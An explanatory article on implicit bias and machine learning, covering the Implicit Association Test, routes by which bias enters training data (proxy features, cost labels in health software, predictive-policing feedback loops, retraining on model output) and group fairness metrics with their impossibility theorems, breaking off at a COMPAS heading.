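# Implicit bias in training data: how machine learning can reproduce or reduce discrimination

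## What is implicit bias, and can a dataset have it?

Implicit bias is a stereotype or prejudice that a person acts on automatically, without meaning to. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to explain discrimination by people who sincerely reject it. The term has since spread to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When those examples are records of human decisions or text that people wrote, a program can learn to disadvantage women or Black people without anyone intending it. Employers, lenders, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such programs, so a bias in one office's old records can affect everyone the program assesses. Machine learning can also reveal existing bias, and in some cases it has led to fairer decisions than people were making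 without it.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes explicit bias as the attitudes, beliefs and preferences about a group that a person consciously holds. People can report these biases when asked, but implicit bias is harder to detect this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home. He may still distrust feedback from female colleagues or hire a man over an equally qualified woman, and a questionnaire about his beliefs would not reveal this.

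Researchers disagree about what Frank's implicit bias is. *Engineering Equity* (Lin, Hung and Huang, 2020), a paper on AI technology meant to improve equity, which it calls "equitech", treats implicit bias as something in the mind that causes behaviour. Lin, Hung and Huang note that the psychologist Jan De Houwer counts the behaviour itself as the bias. On his view, Frank is implicitly biased if cues to a person's group automatically change how he acts, whatever is going on inside him. That makes De Houwer's definition easier to apply to machines.

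### The Implicit Association Test

Asking Frank about his implicit bias doesn't reveal it, so psychologists time his responses instead. The best-known test of this kind is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people had started or completed it about 26 million times by 2019.

*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) used a short version for race. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and each belongs to one of four categories: Black people, White people, good or bad. The participant sorts each item by pressing a left or right key, as quickly and accurately as possible, through five blocks of trials.

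| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (practice) | 16 | Black people | White people |
| 2 (practice) | 16 | Bad | Good |
| 3 (scored) | 32 | Black people, bad | White people, good |
| 4 (practice) | 24 | White people | Black people |
| 5 (scored) | 32 | White people, bad | Black people, good |

Some participants meet the two scored pairings in the opposite order, because order shifts the results a little. The reasoning behind the test is that someone who associates Black people with bad things and White people with good ones will find block 3 easy and block 5 hard. The score, called D, expresses the difference in speed relative to how much that person's speed varies anyway:

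D = (average time in block 5 − average time in block 3) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times across both blocks

Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in block 3 and 850 in block 5, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. Mistakes add to the response time. Researchers interpret a positive score as an implicit preference for White people over Black people. In the larger of two studies by Lai and colleagues, non-Black students at 17 American universities averaged 0.57 before any treatment.

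The test is attractive because it does not rely on what people are willing to say about themselves. But the speed of their responses depends on more than their associations. Older people tend to score higher on the race test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this could reflect stronger preferences or just weaker control over quick responses.

### What the score predicts

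If the IAT score measured a hidden cause of discrimination, people with high scores should discriminate more, and they do, slightly. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), an early and fairly favourable meta-analysis of 122 research reports, found an average correlation of .274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological responses. Squared, that means the score accounts for about 7.5 per cent of the variation. The correlation for self-report was .361, or 13 per cent of the variation, though self-report did worse on socially sensitive topics, where people have reason to adjust their answers. Galvan and Payne think implicit bias matters a good deal, but their *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* (2024) gives a range of only .14 to .24 for predicting discrimination by individuals. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit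 attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of attitudes in general and not just racial ones, found that implicit and explicit attitudes each have a small independent effect, with the explicit effect larger.

Critics and defenders worked together on what is probably the best single test so far. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, gave 2,114 White Americans several indirect measures, several questionnaires and laboratory tasks in which they could discriminate. The indirect measures explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in discrimination beyond what the questionnaires explained, while the questionnaires explained about 45 per cent.

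Even the 2.5 per cent is disputed. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, reanalysed the data on the assumption that both kinds of measure imperfectly reflect one general racial attitude. If they do, each will seem to improve on the other's predictions even when neither has any effect of its own. Once Feraco included a general attitude in the model, the separate contribution of the indirect measures was no longer distinguishable from zero. But with only two kinds of measure reflecting the general attitude, the data alone are not enough to determine how to divide the predictive power between them. The reanalysis therefore shows that the 2.5 per cent depends on the choice of model, but not that the true figure is zero.

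A second problem is that nobody has found a reliable way to change IAT scores lastingly. Lai and colleagues took nine procedures that had lowered race IAT scores in an earlier comparison and tried them on 6,321 students. One had students imagine, in vivid detail, a White man assaulting them and a Black man rescuing them. Another had them resolve to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face. The ninth was a sham that taught students how to fake the test. All nine lowered scores immediately, the real procedures by .35 of a standard deviation on average and the sham by 1.03, so scores can evidently change a lot without a change in attitudes. When the students came back, typically two or three days later, none of the nine still had a reliable effect.

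*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found much the same on a larger scale. Procedures shifted implicit measures by less than .30 of a standard deviation, and most had little effect on behaviour. The analysis found no sign that changes in implicit measures led to changes in behaviour, though this result rests on 63 samples, and Forscher and colleagues warn that poor measurement could be hiding a real link. Still, a lot of bias training assumes that weakening the association will change behaviour, and there is little evidence for that.

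The editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that the test and similar measures add negligible information to self-report. In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski concede significant problems with the research but argue that it still deserves a role in understanding and fighting discrimination. The critics have the stronger case on the narrow question of predicting what a particular manager will do.

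### People or places

Average test scores are much more stable over time than individual scores. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, reanalyzed the student data from the nine procedures and compared scores across sessions. Individuals' earlier and later scores correlated at only .25, while campus averages correlated at .72. Their explanation, the "bias of crowds", is that the test measures associations that a person's surroundings bring to mind, and people on the same campus share surroundings.

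The .25 figure probably exaggerates the contrast, since these students took a shortened test and most had an intervention in between. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a race IAT whose scores correlated at .44 over two months. That is still low for a supposedly settled attitude, compared with .88 for self-reported preference.

Averages are stable partly because of arithmetic. If a student's score is the sum of a campus effect, a personal effect and noise, averaging 300 students cuts the variance from personal effects and noise to one three-hundredth but doesn't reduce the campus effect, so even small differences between campuses stand out. Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that this fully explains the stability, and that implicit bias is a trait of individuals, measured badly. Payne and colleagues accept the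 arithmetic but say that a stable difference between places is worth studying whatever it is called. They also report that American counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 show more implicit bias today, and that present-day segregation and gaps in poverty and upward mobility statistically account for much of the link.

Newer work offers some support for each side. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities*, which draws on tests by 2.7 million people, finds that over short periods, changes in a city's social environment come before changes in its bias. By contrast, *County-to-county migration is associated with county-level racial bias in the United States* proposes that people who move bring their old county's bias with them, and cites evidence that this bias changes little in the first few months. The two accounts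 are compatible if people absorb associations from their surroundings and update them slowly.

This view of people as learners who absorb regularities also makes the comparison with machines persuasive. According to Apsel and Jones, people keep track of which things occur together without trying to, and programs that learn word meanings only from which words appear together in ordinary text form associations that resemble IAT results. Galvan and Payne observe that people readily look for the cause of a chatbot's bias in the text behind it, but look for the cause of a person's bias in that person's character.

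### From Frank's decisions to a dataset

Suppose Frank's firm wants to automate the first round of hiring. It has files on several thousand past applicants and uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. Each past applicant becomes a row of features, the facts the model may use: years of experience, degree, college, postal code. Each row also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is whether Frank hired the person, not whether the person was good at the job, which the firm never learned about the people it rejected.

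In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson illustrates such a program with a simple method called k-nearest neighbours. The program treats each applicant's features as coordinates, so similar applicants lie close together. For a new applicant, it finds the k closest past applicants, say five, and follows the majority of Frank's decisions about them. If Frank hired at least three of the five, the program recommends hiring.

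Now suppose that, among equally qualified applicants, Frank hired 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Sex is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, like race, age or disability, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The firm therefore deletes the sex column. But it keeps the college column, and some applicants attended a women's college. College is then a proxy, meaning a variable that is not itself a protected attribute but correlates with one. Postal code can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. If a new applicant's five nearest neighbours all come from the women's college, and Frank hired from it at his usual rate for women, the chance that he hired at least three of them is about 32 per cent. For an applicant whose neighbours are all men, it is about 68 per cent. Frank's gap of 20 percentage points has grown to more than 36, even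 though the program contains no rule about women.

Real programs did something similar as early as the 1980s. Johnson recounts how St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program, whose author had carefully analysed how staff made their choices. In 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names.

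A dataset has no intentions or automatic reactions, so it cannot be biased in the way Frank is. But it can contain a pattern that disadvantages a group even though no rule names the group, and this is what "implicit bias" means when applied to data. (In optimisation theory, the same phrase has an unrelated meaning, the tendency of a training method to reach certain solutions among the many that fit the data equally well.) The data sense is fairly close to the human one. Johnson argues that some human biases work like the nearest-neighbour program, influencing judgements about people without any stereotype being represented in the mind. On De Houwer's definition, a trained model, unlike its training data, could even be implicitly biased in the literal sense, because cues to a person's group automatically change its output.

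Johnson stresses that carefully collected data can reflect a pattern that discrimination created. Checking the records against reality will not remove such a pattern, because the records are already accurate.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people use "algorithmic bias" for problems at every stage, from the framing of a task to its deployment. The phrase therefore blurs the distinction between biased data, biased output and harm. In the hiring example, the biased data are Frank's files, which do no new harm while they are only stored. The biased output is the model's lower rate of recommendation for women. The harm comes when a qualified woman doesn't get an interview. Any of these can occur without the others. Engineers may correct a model's output without changing the files, a model can serve a group badly because the files contain too few of its members, and no one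 loses a job when researchers produce a skewed recommendation in an audit and then discard it. Deleting the sex column changed the data but left most of the problem in the output.

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a manager marks applicants down for being women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A model that never sees anyone's sex but marks down applicants from a women's college looks at first sight like a case of disparate impact.

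## How does human bias get into training data?

The model in Frank's firm learned its bias from the label, which recorded Frank's own decisions. Bias can also come from the choice of whom to record, from the people and instruments that measure them, and from ordinary language. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) sort the sources of unfairness into four types in *Bias in AI systems*. Historical bias arises when records and text reflect unequal social relations. Selection and measurement bias arises when data collectors omit or mislabel some people more than others. Optimisation bias comes from training itself, because minimising total error can make a model less accurate for a small group. Feedback bias occurs when a model's outputs affect the data that later models learn from.

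### Labels that record past decisions

Mortgage records show historical bias. Ahmad and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid 5.4 to 7.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than White borrowers with comparable credit risk, and up to 13.8 more in mostly minority neighbourhoods. A model trained to predict what lenders charged would reproduce this premium, and a more accurate model would reproduce it more closely.

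Lenders could delete race from their records, as Frank's firm deleted sex. Suppose a bank has 200 past applicants, half White and half Black, all equally creditworthy. Its loan officers approved 70 per cent of the White applicants and 40 per cent of the Black applicants, wherever they lived. But most of the White applicants lived in the north of the city and most of the Black applicants in the south.

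| District | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved | Approval rate for the district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 56 | 20 | 8 | 64% |
| South | 20 | 14 | 80 | 32 | 46% |

The bank deletes race and trains a model on district alone. The model estimates a 64 per cent chance of approval for northern applicants and 46 per cent for southern ones. If it recommends a loan whenever the chance is above half, it approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south. Loans then go to 80 per cent of White applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants, which doubles the officers' gap from 30 points to 60.

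The gap depends a lot on how the bank uses the prediction. If it approved a random 64 per cent of northern applicants and a random 46 per cent of southern ones, the approval rates would be 60.4 per cent for White applicants and 49.6 per cent for Black ones, a gap of 10.8 points. Deleting the protected attribute can therefore narrow or widen the gap, but it won't close it while the proxy remains.

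The bank could also delete district and any other proxies it finds, but a 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, explains why this may not work. In their example, a parole algorithm no longer uses ethnic origin but still uses the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect racial bias in past policing. If most of the useful columns have this problem, the developer has to choose between keeping biased data and having almost no data.

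### A label that stands in for something else

Often nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, so developers train on a related measure instead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a case in American health care. Hospitals and insurers were using commercial software to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

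The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3 per cent of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th percentile for it. Outsiders can rarely examine commercial software, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. The main sample consisted of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

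Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function, and at the threshold for automatic enrolment they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The label caused this, because the developers had trained the software to predict medical costs. It did that about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less. So if a Black patient and a White patient had the same expected costs, the Black patient was likely to be sicker.

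Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' biases also contribute. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

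The paper's abstract highlights a figure from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No hospital could select patients this way, because the swaps use health outcomes that nobody knows in advance.

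In a more practical test, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and varied only what the models predicted. They then tested the models on a third of the data, which they had held back, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
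|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money. Human review did much less than the better label to increase the share of Black patients. The patients who ended up in the programme were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random enrolment among people with similar scores.

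When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. In the 2019 paper, the researchers described this as a first step and hoped for improvements in a later version of the product. *Research Insights*, published by the NIHCM foundation, which funded the study, reports that the researchers later offered free help with removing bias from other health algorithms.

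The new label is also a stand-in. People who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so a count of active conditions may still understate how sick Black patients are. But the case shows how much a developer can achieve, without any special fairness technique, by asking what the label measures.

### Who is in the data, and whose outcome is known

A dataset with accurate labels can still misrepresent a group by including too few of its members. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) surveys many examples, including face datasets with too few darker-skinned people. Text has the same problem. OntoNotes, a standard dataset for training programs to identify who a pronoun refers to, contains far fewer female pronouns than male ones. A program can therefore score well on it overall even if it handles "she" poorly.

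Ahmad and colleagues measure this with a selection ratio, which compares how common a type of person is in the data with how common that type is in the population:

R(x) = share of type x in the data ÷ share of type x in the population

When R(x) = 1, people of type x make up the same share of the data as of the population. By Bayes' rule, R(x) also equals the chance that a person of type x enters the data, divided by the average chance across the population.

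Selection can leave outcomes out of the data, as well as people. Suppose Frank's firm realises that its label records only Frank's opinion, and replaces it with each employee's performance after a year in the job. The new label is better, but it exists only for people Frank hired. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Lenders have it because they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Amsterdam's welfare office had it because its investigation records covered only the people it had chosen to investigate.

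Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied, and 70 of each would have done well. Frank hired 60 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection ratio is 1.2 for men and 0.8 for women. If he chose at random within each sex, 42 of the 60 men and 28 of the 40 women succeeded, which is 70 per cent of each group. An analyst who looks only at the people hired will correctly conclude that men and women do equally well. An analyst who treats every applicant without a good record as a failure will find 42 successes per hundred men and 28 per hundred women. The data also has no record that Frank turned down 42 women who would have done well.

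The problem is harder when Frank doesn't choose at random. If he hired women only when they impressed him in the interview, and never wrote his impressions down, the women he hired would be unusually good, and the model would overrate female applicants in general. So the model's error can go in either direction, and collecting more files from Frank doesn't reveal which.

### Annotators and instruments

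Many labels come from people paid to read a comment or look at a picture and choose a category. Paullada and colleagues argue that this work requires interpretation, although the online platforms that organise it treat the workers as interchangeable. In one dataset for detecting toxic comments, a disproportionate share of the texts mentioning queer identities had the label "toxic". A filter trained on it could learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, regardless of context.

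The rule for combining annotators' answers also affects the labels. If six out of ten annotators find a comment offensive, it is labeled toxic under a majority rule but acceptable under a rule that requires seven. When researchers rebuilt the image dataset ImageNet by following its original procedure, they got very different datasets depending on how much agreement they required.

The tools used to collect data can also work better for some groups than for others. Ahmad and colleagues cite a study in five American metropolitan areas in which commercial speech recognition systems got about twice as many words wrong for Black speakers as for white speakers. Suppose an employer used such a system to transcribe job interviews and then trained a model on the transcripts. The transcripts of Black applicants' answers would contain more errors, and the model could rate those answers lower as a result.

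Sometimes the record of the protected attribute is wrong. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 500 articles on fairness and found that the third most popular dataset was German Credit, which describes loan applicants. Many of the articles use it to test whether a method treats men and women fairly. But documentation that most researchers had overlooked shows that nobody can reliably recover the applicants' sex from the data, so an article could report a fairer result for women without its authors knowing which applicants were women.

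### Word statistics

Even unlabelled text can pass on a bias. As a language model learns to predict words from the words around them, it learns an embedding for each word. An embedding is a list of numbers that reflects the contexts the word appears in. If people write about nurses and women in similar contexts, the embeddings for "nurse" and "woman" end up close together.

An association between women and nursing might simply be accurate, since most nurses are women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines the stereotype that working women are younger than working men, which can be checked. US census data show no systematic age difference between them.

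The researchers took 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", and measured how male or female and how old or young each one was in the embeddings of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Categories that were more male also tended to be older, with a correlation of .87. Eight other models gave similar results. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, women also appeared younger than men.

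Part of this age gap is an accurate record of an unequal industry. Female celebrities on the film site IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male celebrities, based on their real birth dates, which presumably reflects whom studios cast. But Google Images also showed men as older in pictures of occupations in production and service industries, even though women in those industries were older in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined. The comparison is fairly coarse because the census gives age by sex only for whole industries, not for single occupations. Still, it is evidence of a bias that can be detected by comparing the data with reality, unlike the accurate records of discrimination that concern Johnson.

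An experiment with 459 Americans tested whether online pictures of occupations influence beliefs about workers' ages. Some participants searched Google for images of occupations and uploaded one for each, while a control group searched for things like apples and guitars. On average, participants who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed that workers in the occupation were 1.75 years younger than the control group did, while those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed that they were 0.64 years older. The participants picked the pictures themselves, so some of the difference may reflect what they already believed.

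The same stereotype appeared in ChatGPT's output. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. Applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those with men's names. The model then scored the résumés out of 100. Older applicants scored higher, but each additional year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. The pattern is statistically clear but small, and it would matter mainly where an employer ranks many similar résumés and interviews only the top few.

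### When a model's output becomes data

In the earlier examples, the data existed before the model did, but in predictive policing, the model's predictions affect what the police record next. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, PredPol uses the type, place and time of recorded crimes to predict where more will occur. Its makers said that leaving out race protected civil rights.

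In *To Predict and Serve?*, Isaac and Lum (2016) ran the published version of the algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The Markup (2021) reports that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The researchers compared the police records with estimates of where drug users lived, and critics objected that people do not always commit drug crimes near home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, replies that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It also argues that even if the police start with representative data, using the algorithm will make the data unrepresentative.

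Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 51 crimes in A and 49 in B. Each month the software sends the one available patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, and the patrol finds 20 offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

1. In the first month the patrol goes to A, because 51 is more than 49.
2. It finds 20 offences, so A now has 71 recorded crimes and B still has 49.
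3. The software compares 71 with 49 and sends the patrol to A again.
4. Nobody looks in B, so nothing in the records can correct the mistake.

The loop is weaker if residents also report crimes. In the last column of the table, residents of each neighbourhood report 50 crimes a month in addition to those the patrol finds.

| Months | A's share of records, patrols only | A's share of records, with residents' reports |
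|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 59% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 57% |
| 12 | 86% | 58% |

With patrols only, A's share rises towards 100 per cent. With residents' reports added, it levels off at about 58 per cent, even though the patrol still never visits B. Drug possession is closer to the patrol-only case because it has no victim to call the police, while burglary is closer to the case with residents' reports. The Oakland study shows that the software could direct police unequally, but not how strong the loop is in practice, because, as The Markup notes, the study did not use predictions that PredPol had made for a police force.

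Language models may also pass bias to later models through the text they generate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text. Future models will train on some of those pages, so a stereotype in today's output could grow stronger with each new generation of models.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small language model and 27,752 short, human-written professional biographies. After training the model on the real biographies, they gave it the opening words of each one, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results. They repeated this five times. To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two similar occupations, such as nurse and physician, for real people, and compared how often it was right for men and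 for women. Their combined gap score rose from 13.2 to 20.4 after four rounds and was 19.4 after five. The gap was already widening in the first round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had hardly changed.

The rise was not consistent, though. When the researchers prompted the model with three sample biographies instead of an opening, the gap score rose to 18.8 after two rounds and then fell to 13.5, close to where it began. By then the model had become worse at identifying occupations in general, so the smaller gap does not necessarily indicate fairer treatment. In other runs, Proskurina and colleagues carried over only the generated text and started each round with the original model. The gap score still ended at about 18 or 19.

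*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained them repeatedly on their own output. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on documents they had written, the trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs, and growth usually came with less coherent writing. Traits grew reliably only in continual preference training, in which the same model is repeatedly trained to favour its own recent answers over those of the original model. That growth mostly stopped when the researchers restarted from the original model in each round.

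Roe and colleagues did not test stereotypes about gender or race. They also counted a trait as growing only if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100, so they could have missed a slow drift. The biography experiment tested a stereotype, but only on one small model that trained on its own output far more intensively than a commercial model trains on the web. The two studies make amplification a real possibility, most likely when developers keep updating the same model on its own output, but they don't establish that it is happening in the large models people use.

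## How is unequal treatment by a model measured?

An auditor who suspects that a model treats two groups unequally usually starts by comparing its predictions with what actually happened. Suppose a school uses a model to flag pupils who will fail a final exam in two groups of 100. In group A 50 pupils fail and in group B 20 do, so the base rates (the share of each group that has the outcome) are 50 and 20 per cent. In each group the model flags 80 per cent of the pupils who fail, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. In group A it therefore flags 40 of the 50 failing pupils. Those 40 are 80 per cent of its flags, so it flags 50 pupils in all, 10 of them wrongly.

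| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails, flagged (true positives, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Fails, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Passes, flagged (false positives, FP) | 10 | 4 |
| Passes, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 40 | 76 |

The usual measures of group fairness all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | 50% | 20% |
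| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, but the school's model has selection rates that differ by 30 percentage points. Equal error rates, which computer scientists often call equalised odds, require both the false positive rates and the false negative rates to match, and here only the false negative rates do. The model has exactly equal precision across groups, which is called predictive parity.

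Whether this model is fair depends a lot on what happens to a flagged pupil. If flagged pupils get free tutoring, the model looks fair, because it finds the same share of struggling pupils in both groups. But if they are kept out of the advanced class, a pupil in group A who would have passed is four times as likely to lose a place as one in group B.

Many models produce a score, such as a 70 per cent chance of failing, and the user chooses the cut-off. A score is calibrated within groups if it matches the actual failure rate in each group, so that 70 per cent of the pupils who score 70 per cent fail in both A and B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that calibration does not guarantee equal precision. Suppose the school flags everyone who scores above 50 per cent, and all of those pupils score either 60 or 90. If group A has 10 pupils at 60 and 30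 at 90, then 33 of its 40 flagged pupils fail, a precision of 82.5 per cent. If group B has 30 at 60 and 10 at 90, only 27 of 40 fail, or 67.5 per cent. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for turning calibrated scores into decisions with equal precision. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the gap in precision that remains with this method is at most twice the largest calibration error.

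All of these measures compare averages, so they can miss unfairness to particular people. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, but as *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes, there is no generally accepted way to measure similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Testing this takes more than changing the sex on an application form, because other features might also have been different. If one of Frank's female applicants had been a man, for example, she would not have gone to a women's college. To work out which other features would have changed, the auditor needs a theory of cause and effect, which the data alone can't provide.

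Averages can also hide biases that cancel out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the groups' selection rates match. The thesis proposes training a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's prediction for them. If the second model does so better than chance, the first fails the test. The test is strict, since a model could fail it just by using a relevant feature, such as years of experience, that differs between the groups.

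### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rates in the school example differ because the base rates differ. To see why, take a group of n people with base rate p.

1. The model correctly flags TP = n × p × (1 − FNR) people.
2. Precision is TP ÷ (TP + FP), so FP = TP × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.
3. The false positive rate is FP divided by the number of people without the outcome, which is n × (1 − p).

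Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for group B. It follows, as Chouldechova showed, that if a model has equal precision in two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal between the groups. The main exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate.

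Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups and two kinds of balance: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. They showed that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The reasoning is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

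p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or equivalently (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that prediction is perfect.

Statistical parity conflicts with equal error rates too. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a model can satisfy both only if the base rates match or its decisions are random. If the school's model had a false positive rate of 20 per cent and still found 80 per cent of failing pupils in both groups, it would flag 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B.

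These theorems rule out exact equality on all the measures at once, but a better model can still narrow several gaps. If the school raised precision from 80 to 90 per cent in both groups and found as many failing pupils as before, the false positive rates would fall to 8.9 and 2.2 per cent, and the gap between them would shrink from 15 points to less than 7. The ratio would still be four to one, so an auditor who reported only ratios would miss the improvement.

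Small gaps between groups are often acceptable in practice. Suppose group B's base rate were 40 per cent instead of 20, and the model correctly flagged 33 of the group's 40 failing pupils and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 60.

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 16.7% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 17.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 76.7% |

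No gap exceeds 3.4 points, although the base rates are 10 points apart. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but their proof evidently doesn't rule out gaps this small.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found that if gaps of up to 5 points are allowed, many combinations of error rates and precision are possible as long as the base rates are within about 20 points of each other. They then looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In data on employment in New York, they could satisfy all three conditions across racial groups regardless of how many people they selected. In data on results from a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates for rural and urban students were 27 and 8.6 per cent, they could not satisfy them for any number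 of people. Because they selected people using the known outcomes, the experiments show that a nearly fair selection can exist, but not that a model could find one using only what is known in advance.

The theorems also take base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) constructs decision rules that achieve equal error rates and equal precision when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. The identity above implies that a rule with any false positives can do this only if those changes make base rates equal across groups. That is plausible for a rule that rewards studying, for example, but much less so for a medical diagnosis.

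### The COMPAS dispute

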